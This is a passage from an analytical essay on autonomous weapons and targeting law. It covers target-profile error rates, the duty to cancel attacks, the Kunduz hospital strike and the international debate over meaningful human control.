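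The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. In a heavy attack, a crew that stopped to examine each symbol on the screen might let missiles through. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so the board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

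Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley writes that developers didn't fully address the problem in software upgrades and that the warnings didn't reach crew training. He traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Similarly, the analyst's remarks about the Minab school didn't reach the target database, because they were logged in a system that it couldn't read. A known error in a profile is more dangerous in one respect, because every weapon that uses the profile will repeat it.

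### How exposure adds up

The same reasoning applies to the munition over the valley. Suppose its profile wrongly matches 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and six civilian vehicles enter the search area each hour. Then

expected wrongful matches = civilian vehicles entering per hour × hours active × probability of a false match

The expected number of wrongful matches, *m*, is 6 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.12 over two hours and 1.44 over 24 hours. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), or about 11 per cent for the two-hour mission and 76 per cent for the 24-hour one. The inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently at a steady average rate.

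The next table starts with the 24-hour mission and changes one setting at a time.

| Setting | Civilian vehicles per hour | Hours active | False-match probability | Expected wrongful matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mission | 6 | 24 | 1% | 1.44 | 76% |
| Smaller area with half the traffic | 3 | 24 | 1% | 0.72 | 51% |
| Shorter period | 6 | 2 | 1% | 0.12 | 11% |
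| Narrower profile | 6 | 24 | 0.2% | 0.29 | 25% |
| All three changes | 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.012 | 1% |

Reducing the search area protects civilians only if it leaves out places with traffic. If staff remove an empty hillside but keep the main road, they can halve the area without protecting anyone. Shortening the mission can reduce the risk by more than the formula implies if it avoids busy hours, because a 24-hour mission will include the morning, when farmers drive to market.

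A narrower profile usually misses more real targets. Suppose an enemy tank enters the valley every two hours on average and the original profile matches 90 per cent of tanks. The munition finds 0.45 tanks an hour and wrongly matches 0.06 civilian vehicles an hour. Each munition can strike only once, so about 12 per cent of strikes will hit a civilian vehicle. If the narrower profile matches only 60 per cent of tanks but also only 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles, the share of strikes that hit a civilian vehicle falls to about 4 per cent, but more missions will end without finding a tank.

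These percentages depend heavily on how many tanks are in the area. If the enemy withdraws most of its force and one tank arrives every 20 hours, the original profile will find 0.045 tanks an hour and still match 0.06 civilian vehicles, so 57 per cent of strikes will hit civilian vehicles. If no tanks remain, all of them will. A test of how well the munition distinguishes tanks from cars wouldn't reveal this difference, because neither the munition nor the profile has changed. Article 36 similarly notes that with a single-strike weapon, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

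The weakest assumption is that matches are independent. Suppose the traffic consists of the same six local vehicles, each passing once an hour, and a vehicle that matches once will match every time. The expected number of matches over 24 hours is still 1.44, but the chance of at least one falls to about 6 per cent, because it depends only on whether any of the six has an engine that matches the profile. Shortening the mission to two hours wouldn't lower that chance. Staff would do better to find out which vehicles the villagers drive and test the profile on them.

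Limiting the number of strikes gives people a chance to discover a mistake before the weapon repeats it, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. If a commander sends ten munitions with the same target profile into a valley and nobody reviews the results until all ten have struck, a fault in the profile could kill people in ten vehicles.

### Limits on targets, surroundings and time

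*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes three kinds of control to deal with this uncertainty. They apply to the weapon's settings, the surroundings in which it operates, and the people who supervise it.

The settings would restrict the types of target, the task, the area and duration of the search, and the effects of each strike. They should also allow someone to deactivate the weapon, and make it fail safely. Restricting the type of target works best with objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles. A user can sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching a warship's profile will still be a lawful target an hour later. This assumption is much riskier for a bridge or a house, because a sensor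 will still recognise the structure's shape after soldiers have stopped using it.

Forces can control a weapon's surroundings by using it only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it operates. International rules already require forces to fence, mark and monitor certain minefields. Article 36 warns that fences decay, that the soldiers watching them may have to flee, and that such measures tend to make civilians responsible for staying away. A fence around a search area can also lead commanders to treat anyone who gets past it as an enemy, the same mistake that free-fire zones encourage.

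Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable situations. A supervisor must be able to intervene if the target's status or surroundings change. They also want limits on how fast a weapon works, since a person who has 20 seconds to understand why an object matched the target profile has little chance of correcting a mistake. Such limits are hard to apply to missile defence, where forces automate the response because people are too slow. A stronger reason to let a missile defence system fire without a person's approval is that hardly anything civilian should match its target profile.

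They don't propose a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, because the right limit depends on the weapon and the place. With the same 1 per cent error rate, the exposure formula gives no expected wrongful matches with civilian vessels for a 24-hour search over water with no civilian traffic. It gives 12 wrongful matches for a two-hour search over a junction with 600 civilian vehicles an hour. A fixed two-hour limit would forbid the first search but allow the second, which is far more dangerous to civilians.

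Specialists at the SIPRI–ICRC workshop disagreed about whether these limits are permanent. Some thought better technology could eventually overcome them, so users might need to control weapons less during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements about each attack, however good the weapon is. Both groups accepted all three kinds of control as a minimum for now.

Article 36 would go further and ban profiles that represent people, on the ground that killing someone for matching a pattern of sensor data is degrading, even if that person is a soldier. It would also ban weapons that change their own profiles after activation. A commander's approval of one profile would not cover a strike based on a profile the software developed later.

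Lawyers also disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in direct danger. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects something. If it begins at activation, the munition's attack lasts from 14:00 until 15:40, and the duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful applies throughout, even while the munition finds nothing.

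Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that checking a category of target isn't enough. The operator chooses the category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon finds an individual vehicle that appears to belong to it. He reads Article 57 as requiring verification of the actual object under attack, which the operator can't fully complete when activating the weapon. He contrasts this with the ICRC's suggestion that the operator must complete verification before launch.

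His argument fits the valley example well. At 14:00 the commander can confirm that tanks of this type are lawful targets and that some were there at noon, but nobody can verify the vehicle that will match at 15:40, because nobody has found it yet. If the ICRC is right that verification must be complete by launch, forces could probably use such weapons only where everything that might match is certain to be a lawful target. If Sari is right, a person with an abort link or the machine itself would have to do some of the verification in flight. Whether a machine can lawfully do any of it is part of the wider dispute about human control.

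### American policy and current use

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording could allow a person to exercise judgement when launching a weapon and not again before each strike.

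Gallego (2026), a US senator, says the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, are "geographically delimited in use" and allow for termination. The last two requirements correspond to the search area and the abort link. They do not specify how large the area may be, so the commander is responsible for choosing one small enough to know something about.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording. Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for target profiles, because people use testing to discover what matches them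 besides the intended targets.

Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 that a revised American targeting manual, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. According to the manual, humans currently initiate actions, but the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The manual acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply those guidelines. The latest edition available to the public is from 2018.

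A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Phalanx gun can automatically select and fire on aircraft that meet its criteria, so the statement can be true only if the official didn't count the gun's older automatic software as AI. Whether that software counts as AI makes little difference to the danger for people aboard those aircraft.

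Public evidence makes it hard to tell how often forces now let weapons choose individual targets on land. Just Security noted in July 2026 that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator still selects the targets. A commander could remove the operator's role by changing an order or a setting, and a video of the drone hitting a truck wouldn't show whether anyone had selected that truck.

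## Checking and cancelling an approved attack

People can reconsider most attacks after approving them. A pilot may see washing hung out at a supposed barracks, or an analyst may open a newer photograph of the target while the missile crew is still waiting for orders. The law of war then requires someone to act on the new information. Operators can't call off a loitering munition that has no abort link once they have launched it, and it strikes whatever matches its target profile.

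### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend even an approved attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, as hospitals do, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

The treaty places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its rule on cancelling an attack does not specify who must act. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an outline for teachers and students, lists cancelling as a general duty, separate from the additional duties of planners and decision-makers. A gunner who recognises that the target is a hospital would therefore have to stop, even though he did not choose it.

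A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) said the duty to take precautions is continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes continuing during it. The speaker said it falls on anyone with both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. Some governments have declared that certain precautions bind only commanders above a particular level, but the speaker saw no reason to read that limit into the text.

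The rule's weakness is the phrase "becomes apparent". A missile crew hundreds of kilometres away can't see pupils arriving at a school, and a shopkeeper across the road who can see them has no way of calling the crew. Taken alone, the rule would let an attacker avoid ever having to cancel by arranging for nobody to look. The separate duties to verify targets and to take constant care to spare civilians partly prevent this. But a force that brings few cameras, radios and staff can feasibly check less, and so may also be held responsible for less.

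### Four things a check needs

To stop a mistaken strike, someone has to observe the target and know why a commander approved it, or be able to ask someone who does. A drone pilot who sees lorries leaving a warehouse can't tell whether that matters without knowing whether the commander wanted to destroy the lorries or the building. Someone with authority to cancel the attack then has to hear about the problem in time to stop it.

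A check fails if any one of these four parts fails. If each part works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole check works only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Money spent on a better camera does little good if the person watching the screen can rarely reach someone with authority. If word gets through only 30 per cent of the time and the other three parts each work 95 per cent of the time, the check works in about 26 per cent of cases. Making those three parts perfect would raise this only to 30 per cent, while doubling the reliability of the weak part would raise it to 51 per cent.

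These figures are invented, and real failures often aren't independent. One broken radio can stop the observer from both learning the reasons for the strike and reporting that they no longer hold.

### The hospital at Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, a transport aircraft fitted with heavy guns, fired 211 rounds at a hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also called Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital. American investigators counted at least 30 people killed and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff.

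The Taliban had captured the city on 28 September, and American special forces had fought their way back in with Afghan troops two days later. The hospital had been in the Pentagon's no-strike database since October 2014. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September, and at least 35 people in the American and NATO commands received them by email before the attack, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

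The crew received none of this. They had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, without their usual briefing or a chart of protected sites. An officer at headquarters emailed them the hospital's location at 18:47, but the email never arrived, and at 21:09 the aircraft's data link failed. Nobody at headquarters confirmed that the crew had received the information. The voice radio still worked, and someone could have read out the coordinates over it in the five hours between the data link failure and the first shot.

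That night, Afghan forces planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they believed the Taliban held. The American ground commander's air controller, a soldier who directs aircraft by radio, gave the aircraft's crew the correct coordinates. But Campbell (2015), then the general commanding US forces in Afghanistan, explains in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that the crew had moved about eight miles (13 kilometres) away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. At that distance the aircraft's sensors were less accurate and pointed to an open field. The crew looked nearby for a building that would make sense as a target and found the hospital.

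### Who could have stopped it

The crew watched the hospital for most of the 68 minutes before they fired, and saw nine people walking about or sitting in chairs, with no visible weapons. They also tracked the Afghan convoy, which was still about nine kilometres from its target and not under attack. The investigators found that nothing the crew saw amounted to a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

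The crew probably wouldn't have learned that the building was a hospital by watching for longer. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof, but there was no red cross or red crescent, and the crew couldn't make out any sign of protected status in the dark. At least one crew member had watched the same site on an earlier mission without finding out what it was.

The crew also knew little about the reasons for the strike. Afghan troops had described the target through an interpreter. Neither the American ground commander nor his controller could see the building, but they didn't tell the crew this. The controller referred to the compound "that your sensor is on right now", which made it sound as if he was watching the aircraft's video.

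The crew kept asking for confirmation, and each answer made them more confident in the wrong building. When they first asked whether the large compound was the target, the controller said yes within about 15 seconds. Later he described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the real target had a vehicle gate only on the south. Finally, he confirmed that the target was T-shaped, again relying on what the Afghans had said.

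The ground commander later told investigators he had believed that enemy fire had pinned down the convoy near the target. The investigators found this implausible. If he did believe it, the crew could have corrected him at once, because they were watching the convoy. But the controller cited self-defence over the radio without mentioning any attack on the convoy. A one-sentence reason for the strike would have given the crew a claim they could check.

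The operator of the aircraft's television camera had the best grounds for doubt, but he wasn't one of the several people with authority to stop the attack. When the aircraft moved back over the city, he entered the coordinates again, and the camera pointed to the real target. He told the crew that he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator replied "Copy", and the pilot didn't respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which had been true only from the distant orbit. He didn't mention that they now led to a second compound.

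One minute before the crew fired, another officer on board radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram Airfield, where staff had access to the no-strike list. Nobody there acknowledged the message or checked the coordinates.

| | Gunship crew | Ground commander | Headquarters staff at Bagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they see the hospital? | Yes | No | No, because the aircraft couldn't send video |
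| Did they know the reasons for the strike? | Only in part | Yes, though his information was second-hand | No |
| Did they have the hospital's location? | No | His unit did | Yes |
| Could they stop the attack? | Yes, through the aircraft commander | Yes | Yes |
| How long did they have before the first shot? | 68 minutes | 68 minutes | Less than a minute |

Together, the crew and headquarters had everything they needed to prevent the attack. But only headquarters had the list of protected sites, and staff there had less than a minute to act, whereas the crew had an hour.

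From 2:19, eleven minutes after the first shot, MSF staff phoned and messaged American officials to report that someone was bombing the hospital. An operations centre asked the crew for their target's coordinates, and then whether their fire was affecting a compound to the south, but it didn't order them to stop. At 2:33 an officer there said the crew were hitting the trauma centre. They fired the last round at 2:37.

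CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38, once he realised the mistake. Campbell said the aircraft had already stopped firing by the time commanders understood the mistake. The investigators' timeline fits Campbell's account better, because it puts the order to cease fire a minute after the last round.

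If the crew fired at a steady rate, they fired about 130 of the 211 rounds after MSF first called. The operations centre did not interrupt the attack while it tried to establish what had happened, although the treaty allows an attacker to suspend an attack as well as cancel it. Ordering the crew to hold fire for five minutes would have required much less certainty than cancelling the mission, and the staff could have compared the coordinates in that time.

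### Why people carry on with a plan

Many advance decisions take the form "if X appears, do Y", which psychologists call an if-then plan. A checkpoint guard who has rehearsed "if a car passes the second sign, fire a flare" doesn't need to think through the options while the car approaches.

The disadvantage of approving an attack in advance is that people may check whether the expected target has appeared without asking whether the attack still makes sense. They may also identify the target too readily because they have been waiting for it. At Kunduz, the crew were looking for a large compound near a set of coordinates, and the hospital fit that description.

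Aviation safety specialists use the term plan continuation for a related mistake, in which a crew carries on with its plan after conditions have changed. A pilot may continue towards his planned airport as the weather worsens because each change seems too small to justify turning back. If he had met the final conditions all at once, he might never have started the approach.

Something like this may have happened in the gunship. Soon after finding the hospital, an officer updated the fire-control system with its position, "since that's most likely what it is", which made a guess the stored target. When the coordinates later led to a different compound, the crew had to reconcile that with the building they had already been watching for some time. They trusted the description instead of the coordinates, and Campbell says they "remained fixated" on the description.

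But the case doesn't prove that prior commitment caused the mistake. A fresh crew arriving at 2:00 with the same description might also have chosen the hospital, since its gate was on the correct side. The investigators also blamed poor communication, missing information and equipment failures, and the ground force had been fighting for days with little rest. The crew did act on their doubts by asking the controller several questions.

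Laboratory experiments can't settle how strong this effect is in combat. A volunteer who presses one key for an armed figure on a screen and another for an unarmed one is in no danger and can't kill anybody. The experimenter also knows the correct answer for every picture, but nobody over Kunduz knew the correct answer there. An if-then plan that makes volunteers faster and more accurate with clear pictures could make soldiers faster but less accurate when the cue is ambiguous.

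Aviation research has different limits. Accident investigators mostly see flights that ended badly, not the many on which a crew continued and landed safely, so it is hard to know how often continuing was a mistake. A pilot who flies into a storm also risks his own life, which gives him a strong reason to turn back. A gunship crew faces no such danger from attacking the wrong building, which suggests that crews in combat are more likely to carry on with a bad plan. However, an aircraft on approach keeps descending unless the pilot intervenes, while a gunner has to act to fire, which suggests that combat crews are less likely to carry on.

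Commanders can use the same technique to make people stop. A crew could rehearse the plan "if the coordinates and the description point to different buildings, hold fire and read both sets of coordinates to the controller". The camera operator could then have cited that rule without having to defend a doubt, and "Copy" would clearly have been an inadequate answer.

### Friction and the price of delay

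Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the slow points in targeting, which they call "friction", are useful because they give people time to verify information, doubt it and make legal assessments. They think software that produces thousands of suggested targets takes away this time and leaves officers mainly approving what appears on their screens. They also worry that speed will change the law in practice. If most officers spend two minutes on a target, lawyers may come to regard two minutes of checking as all that is feasible.

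The Kunduz attack supports part of their argument. The gunship took off early to save time, so the crew missed the briefing that would normally have given them the no-strike information. But they then had more than an hour to look at the hospital, without targeting software speeding up the process, and they still attacked it. The extra time let them develop doubts but didn't put them in touch with anyone who could resolve them.

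Friction also slows down cancellation. While people in the hospital were dying, MSF's warning went by phone to an operations centre, then to the ground commander, his controller and finally the aircraft. A force that wants careful attacks needs a quick way to stop them as well as a slow process before firing.

The main objection to slowing an attack down is that delay can also kill people. A missile launcher may fire while officers discuss whether to attack it, or soldiers under attack may die waiting for air support. The law has long recognised such emergencies. A 1907 convention on naval bombardment let a commander attack military targets in an undefended town immediately if he could allow the enemy no delay, but he still had to take all due measures to limit the harm to the town.

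Suppose a final check takes two minutes and would catch four out of five mistaken targets. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the target is wrong, and a mistaken strike would kill 30 people, the check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 lives on average. If the target is a headquarters that will still be there in two minutes, the delay does almost no harm. If it is a machine gun killing one soldier every three minutes, the delay leads to about 0.67 deaths, so on these numbers the crew should fire without the check. If the chance of error rises to 5 per cent, the check saves 1.2 lives, which is more than the delay loses. These figures also leave out that a strike on the wrong building would leave the machine gun firing.

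Claims of urgency therefore need checking too. The ground commander said he thought the convoy was under fire, and Campbell says headquarters also believed the ground force needed immediate protection. But the convoy was kilometres away and nobody was attacking it, so two more minutes of delay would have done little harm. Just Security notes that the investigators didn't consider the compound a time-sensitive target and thought the behaviour of the nine people called for further investigation.

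### Four safeguards and what they cost

Armed forces can build checks into an approval when they issue it. One way to compare these checks is by the time each would add to the prepared strike on the missile launcher, which took 18 of the 25 minutes available. The added times below are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Minutes added if nothing is wrong | Minutes added if it forces a review | Arrival of the weapon after a successful review |
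|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on the approval | 0 | 20 | 38 minutes, too late |
| Named changes that require a new review | 0 | 5 | 23 minutes, in time |
| Alert that blocks the strike | Less than 1 | 10 | About 28 minutes, too late |
| Final look before release | 0, because the 18 minutes already include it | 0, because the officer either fires or cancels | 18 minutes, in time |

An expiry date adds no work at the moment of attack if staff have already renewed the approval, but renewals take time. If each takes half an hour, 100 approvals that last a day need 50 hours of work every day, while 100 that last a week need about seven. A sensible period might be weeks for a bunker and hours for a person.

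The American troops who moved into Kunduz on 30 September expected to stay in their position for 24 hours. They were still there on the night of 2 October, and no specific plan covered that night's operation. An approval that expired after 24 hours would have forced a review before the attack. But the review might not have helped, because the planning process didn't require staff to consult the no-strike list. Lawyers had reviewed the plan of 30 September, but nobody had considered the list, although it was available. The command changed the procedure later in October.

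Naming the changes that require a new review is usually quicker than making every approval expire, because staff reconsider only the approvals that a change affects. Planners could have listed in advance the loss of the aircraft's data link and a conflict between the coordinates and the description, both of which occurred that night. But they have to anticipate what might go wrong, and they could easily leave out something like the queue at the water truck.

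A blocking alert stops a strike until someone supplies new evidence, such as a recent picture. By contrast, a senior officer could override the warnings about old records before the Minab strike. Blocking alerts must be rare, or crews will find ways around them. Suppose a city has four protected sites per square kilometre, scattered at random. Software that blocks any aim point within 200 metres of a site would block about 40 per cent of aim points. A 50-metre limit would block only about 3 per cent, but it might fail to block a strike on the far wing of a large hospital if staff had recorded the building as a single point rather than an outline.

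After the Kunduz attack, the command began loading the no-strike database into aircraft before take-off, according to CENTCOM (2016). A crew that loses its data link can still look up a hospital. CENTCOM doesn't mention a lock on the guns, so a crew could presumably still fire without checking the database. The command also verified the coordinates of MSF and similar facilities, and told MSF how to contact its command centre directly. People under attack can use this direct line to report what is being hit. An enemy could misuse it by reporting a false hospital, but suspending the attack only briefly while staff checked the list would limit the damage.

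A final look before release takes the least effort of the four safeguards, and is the only one that can catch a change in the last few minutes. It does little good if the same people look at the same building with the same mistaken belief, as the crew at Kunduz did for an hour. A better check would require the crew to read the coordinates of their aim point to someone with the no-strike list and wait for a reply. The Kunduz crew sent those coordinates but fired without waiting for an answer. Waiting might have taken two minutes, or longer if the radio was busy. A crew supporting soldiers under heavy fire would need an exception, but it would have to depend on visible evidence of an attack. Otherwise, a ground commander's belief that the convoy was under fire would have been enough to skip the check at Kunduz.

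## Whether deciding in advance counts as human control

At Kunduz, several people could have stopped the gunship at any point until it fired its last round. Nobody can stop a munition without an abort link after launch, so whoever launches it relies entirely on decisions people made beforehand. Governments have argued at the United Nations for more than ten years about whether people still control such an attack. Many say they want "meaningful human control", but they haven't agreed on what it means.

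### Complete control before launch

Those who think advance decisions are enough argue that a commander controls an attack by determining what the weapon hits, where, when and how. Planners can settle all of this before launch by choosing the target or type of target, marking out the search area, setting the hours and picking the warhead. If the weapon then works as expected, it does nothing that they haven't chosen or accepted as a risk. On this view, a supervisor with an abort button is an extra safeguard that some attacks don't need.

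Roorda concentrates on the person who decides to pass the point of no return. That person needs to know at least the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation might change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. Anyone who isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful should postpone or cancel the attack. Staff can also reduce the uncertainty, for instance by shortening the mission or by choosing targets that don't resemble anything civilian in the area. Roorda adds that no rule of war requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality, and that the law applies to the effects of a human decision to use it.

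He points out the paradox that a sophisticated weapon may be capable of complex missions, but a commander may limit it to simple ones if they can't tell how it would respond to complex ones.

Tim McFarland argued on the ICRC's blog in 2018 that autonomous control is "an exercise of human control", because people wrote the steps that the weapon's software follows or specified how it would learn them. In his view, an army that uses such a weapon replaces a decision that someone would have made during the attack with a procedure that people defined earlier, rather than handing the decision to a machine. He still thinks forces should use an autonomous weapon only as far as they can show that it keeps to the commander's intent and the law, which may or may not require someone to watch it.

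The programmers are the weak point in this account. They may have finished their work in another country five years before the attack, and they know how the weapon reacts to a hot engine but nothing about the village beside the road. Their procedure becomes a decision about this village only when a commander who knows the place chooses to use the weapon there. Weapons that keep learning are an even harder case. Someone replying in the comments under the essay accepts that developers would have to restrict in advance what a weapon could learn, but leaves open whether they would have to foresee every change or only keep the weapon's behaviour within acceptable limits.

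Ekelhof's essay *Autonomous weapons*, on the same ICRC blog, describes an ordinary mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff have already validated the compound, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the bombs. The pilot flies to within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it. He typically doesn't see the compound, and he never gathers intelligence about it or does a legal analysis.

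Article 36 has argued that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't exercise human control in any substantive sense. One could reply that the pilot knows what he is bombing and what the bomb will do. Ekelhof thinks it may be better to ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions than whether one person does, because analysts, lawyers, commanders and crews share control over an attack.

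Roorda and Ekelhof both emphasise planning, but their accounts conflict in one respect. Roorda requires that someone know enough, at the point of no return, to be convinced that the attack will be lawful. Ekelhof's pilot mostly trusts his superiors, who trust their analysts. At Minab, one analyst's remarks about the site never reached the target database. Many people can therefore share control over an attack without any of them knowing enough to meet Roorda's requirement.

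### Shells and cruise missiles

Older weapons don't allow a human decision just before impact either. A gunner can't recall a shell. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a target 800 kilometres away, and its operators' control ends at launch unless they can redirect it in flight. Yet few people deny that artillery officers control their guns. If an hour without a human decision is acceptable for a cruise missile, the same hour can't by itself make a loitering munition uncontrolled.

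This is true but incomplete, because the missile crew has chosen a particular building, while the munition's crew has chosen only a type of vehicle. Civilians may move into the building or walk up to a tank after launch, but the munition may also attack the wrong vehicle. Lengthening the flight from one hour to two barely raises the chance that a barracks has become a school, but it doubles the number of passing vehicles that might match the target profile.

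Government experts drawing up rules in Geneva made a similar distinction in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their chair explained that "specific group of targets" in their description of an autonomous weapon means targets that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If those people have chosen only a category, and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

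The experts disagreed about whether the moment of engagement should also matter. One delegation argued, according to another United Nations transcript, that it shouldn't, because once personnel have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement, no matter when the weapon strikes.

Critics of autonomous weapons can also cite how armies use artillery. Armies place observers where they can see the shells land, so that someone can correct the fire or stop it. A commander who bans unobserved fire into towns does so because it is dangerous to fire without a final check of the target. A shell's flight is also short, so an observer who sees an empty street can be fairly confident that it will still be empty when the shell lands a minute later. The observer could not be as confident about the street two hours later.

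### What a person adds at the end

Armed forces can involve people in an attack to different degrees. A person may choose each target and fire. Software may propose targets for a person to approve one by one, or it may attack unless someone vetoes the strike in the time available. At the lowest degree of involvement, software attacks without giving anyone the chance to approve or veto the strike. A force that relies on advance decisions alone falls into this last category, however thorough its planning.

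Opponents want people to be more involved than this, partly because a person can act as a fail-safe. Somebody watching the road might notice a queue at a water truck that the planners hadn't foreseen. Opponents also think the decision should belong to a moral agent, someone who can understand that he is about to kill and can answer for it. An officer who approves a target profile has decided about tanks or fighters in general, and may never know anything about the people the weapon kills.

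Some therefore ask for control before, during and after an attack. Beforehand, people test the weapon and train its users. During the attack they must be able to intervene, and afterwards they investigate what happened and hold those responsible to account. On this view, good preparation doesn't make up for being unable to intervene.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the experts' last session, includes an exchange between diplomats about whether a decision before activation is enough. Norway's delegate said that it can be, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change, and people must then still be able to apply their new judgement to the weapon. Pakistan's delegate said that a commander could plan an attack very carefully and still be unable to restrain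 the weapon once it was in use.

Singapore's delegate objected that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it wasn't asking for constant control, only that someone be able to act on a judgement at the moment the law requires it. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the law will rarely require a new judgement in the seconds before a ship's gun hits an incoming missile, unless an airliner or a friendly aircraft strays into the line of fire.

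Those who rely on advance decisions can also argue that people perform badly at the last moment. The crew over Kunduz watched a hospital for an hour and then attacked it, and a human crew fired the Patriot that killed two British airmen. Suppose a weapon is about to strike 100 vehicles, four of them civilian. A supervisor with 20 seconds to check each vehicle recognises one of the four and stops that strike, which leaves three wrongful strikes. If the force instead spends the money for the supervisor on testing the target profile against local vehicles, and this halves the false matches, two wrongful strikes remain.

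Opponents could answer that the force should do both, which would leave one or two wrongful strikes on average. They could also say that testing helps only with vehicles somebody thinks to test, and that the designers chose to give the supervisor 20 seconds. A supervisor with so little time is much like Article 36's button-presser, so his failures don't show that a well-informed person with more time would also fail.

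The argument about moral agency is different because it doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. McFarland recognises this, and suggests that anyone persuaded that autonomous weapons offend human dignity, the principles of humanity or the public conscience could ask for a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement, without calling it control. That would make the debate clearer, since someone can accept that a machine would hit the right target and still want a person to take part in the killing. But those who make these arguments would still want governments to adopt the requirement, whatever it was called.

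### Accuracy, lawful judgement and the freedom to spare

People might demand human control so that weapons hit only the right targets, so that somebody applies the law to each attack, or so that somebody is free not to kill. Deciding in advance serves these aims to very different degrees.

Accuracy is the easiest thing to arrange in advance. Staff can test a target profile, update records and keep the weapon away from busy roads, then measure how often it strikes the wrong thing. If an unsupervised weapon makes fewer mistakes than a supervised one in the same conditions, accuracy doesn't require a supervisor. How long the accuracy lasts depends on the kind of target.

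Lawful judgement is harder to supply in advance, though perhaps not as hard as critics suggest. The British delegate pointed out that Article 57 deals with expected harm and anticipated military advantage. Every judgement about proportionality involves prediction, because even a pilot directly above a target has to judge what will happen when the bomb lands. A commander who decides in advance has to predict further ahead than the pilot but makes the same kind of judgement.

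Israel's delegate went further and objected to draft wording that might require a human determination for every use of a weapon. He wanted the text to focus instead on whether the use complies with the law. That standard is hard to apply to proportionality, because nobody can tell from an attack's results alone whether the expected harm was excessive. The answer depends on what the attackers expected and how they weighed it, so someone has to weigh it at some stage.

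The ICRC's delegate told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A judgement made before launch can meet this requirement if the facts behind it are likely to hold until impact. Otherwise, somebody needs a way to revise the judgement.

A soldier's freedom to spare an enemy matters when killing him would be lawful. The law of war usually permits a sniper to shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a river, but doesn't require it. The sniper may not want to kill a naked man with soap in his hair, and he can hold fire even if it angers his officers. Suppose soldiers have 1,000 opportunities for lawful shots and hold fire in 20 of them. A machine that applied the law perfectly and took every lawful shot would kill those 20 men as well, and its record for accuracy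 and legal compliance would be flawless.

Commanders can show some mercy in advance, by forbidding attacks on a retreating column or deciding not to launch a weapon at all. But a rule made in advance can protect only the kinds of people its drafters had in mind, and only if the weapon's sensors can recognise them. The sniper may respond to something nobody would have thought to put in a rule, such as the man singing to himself.

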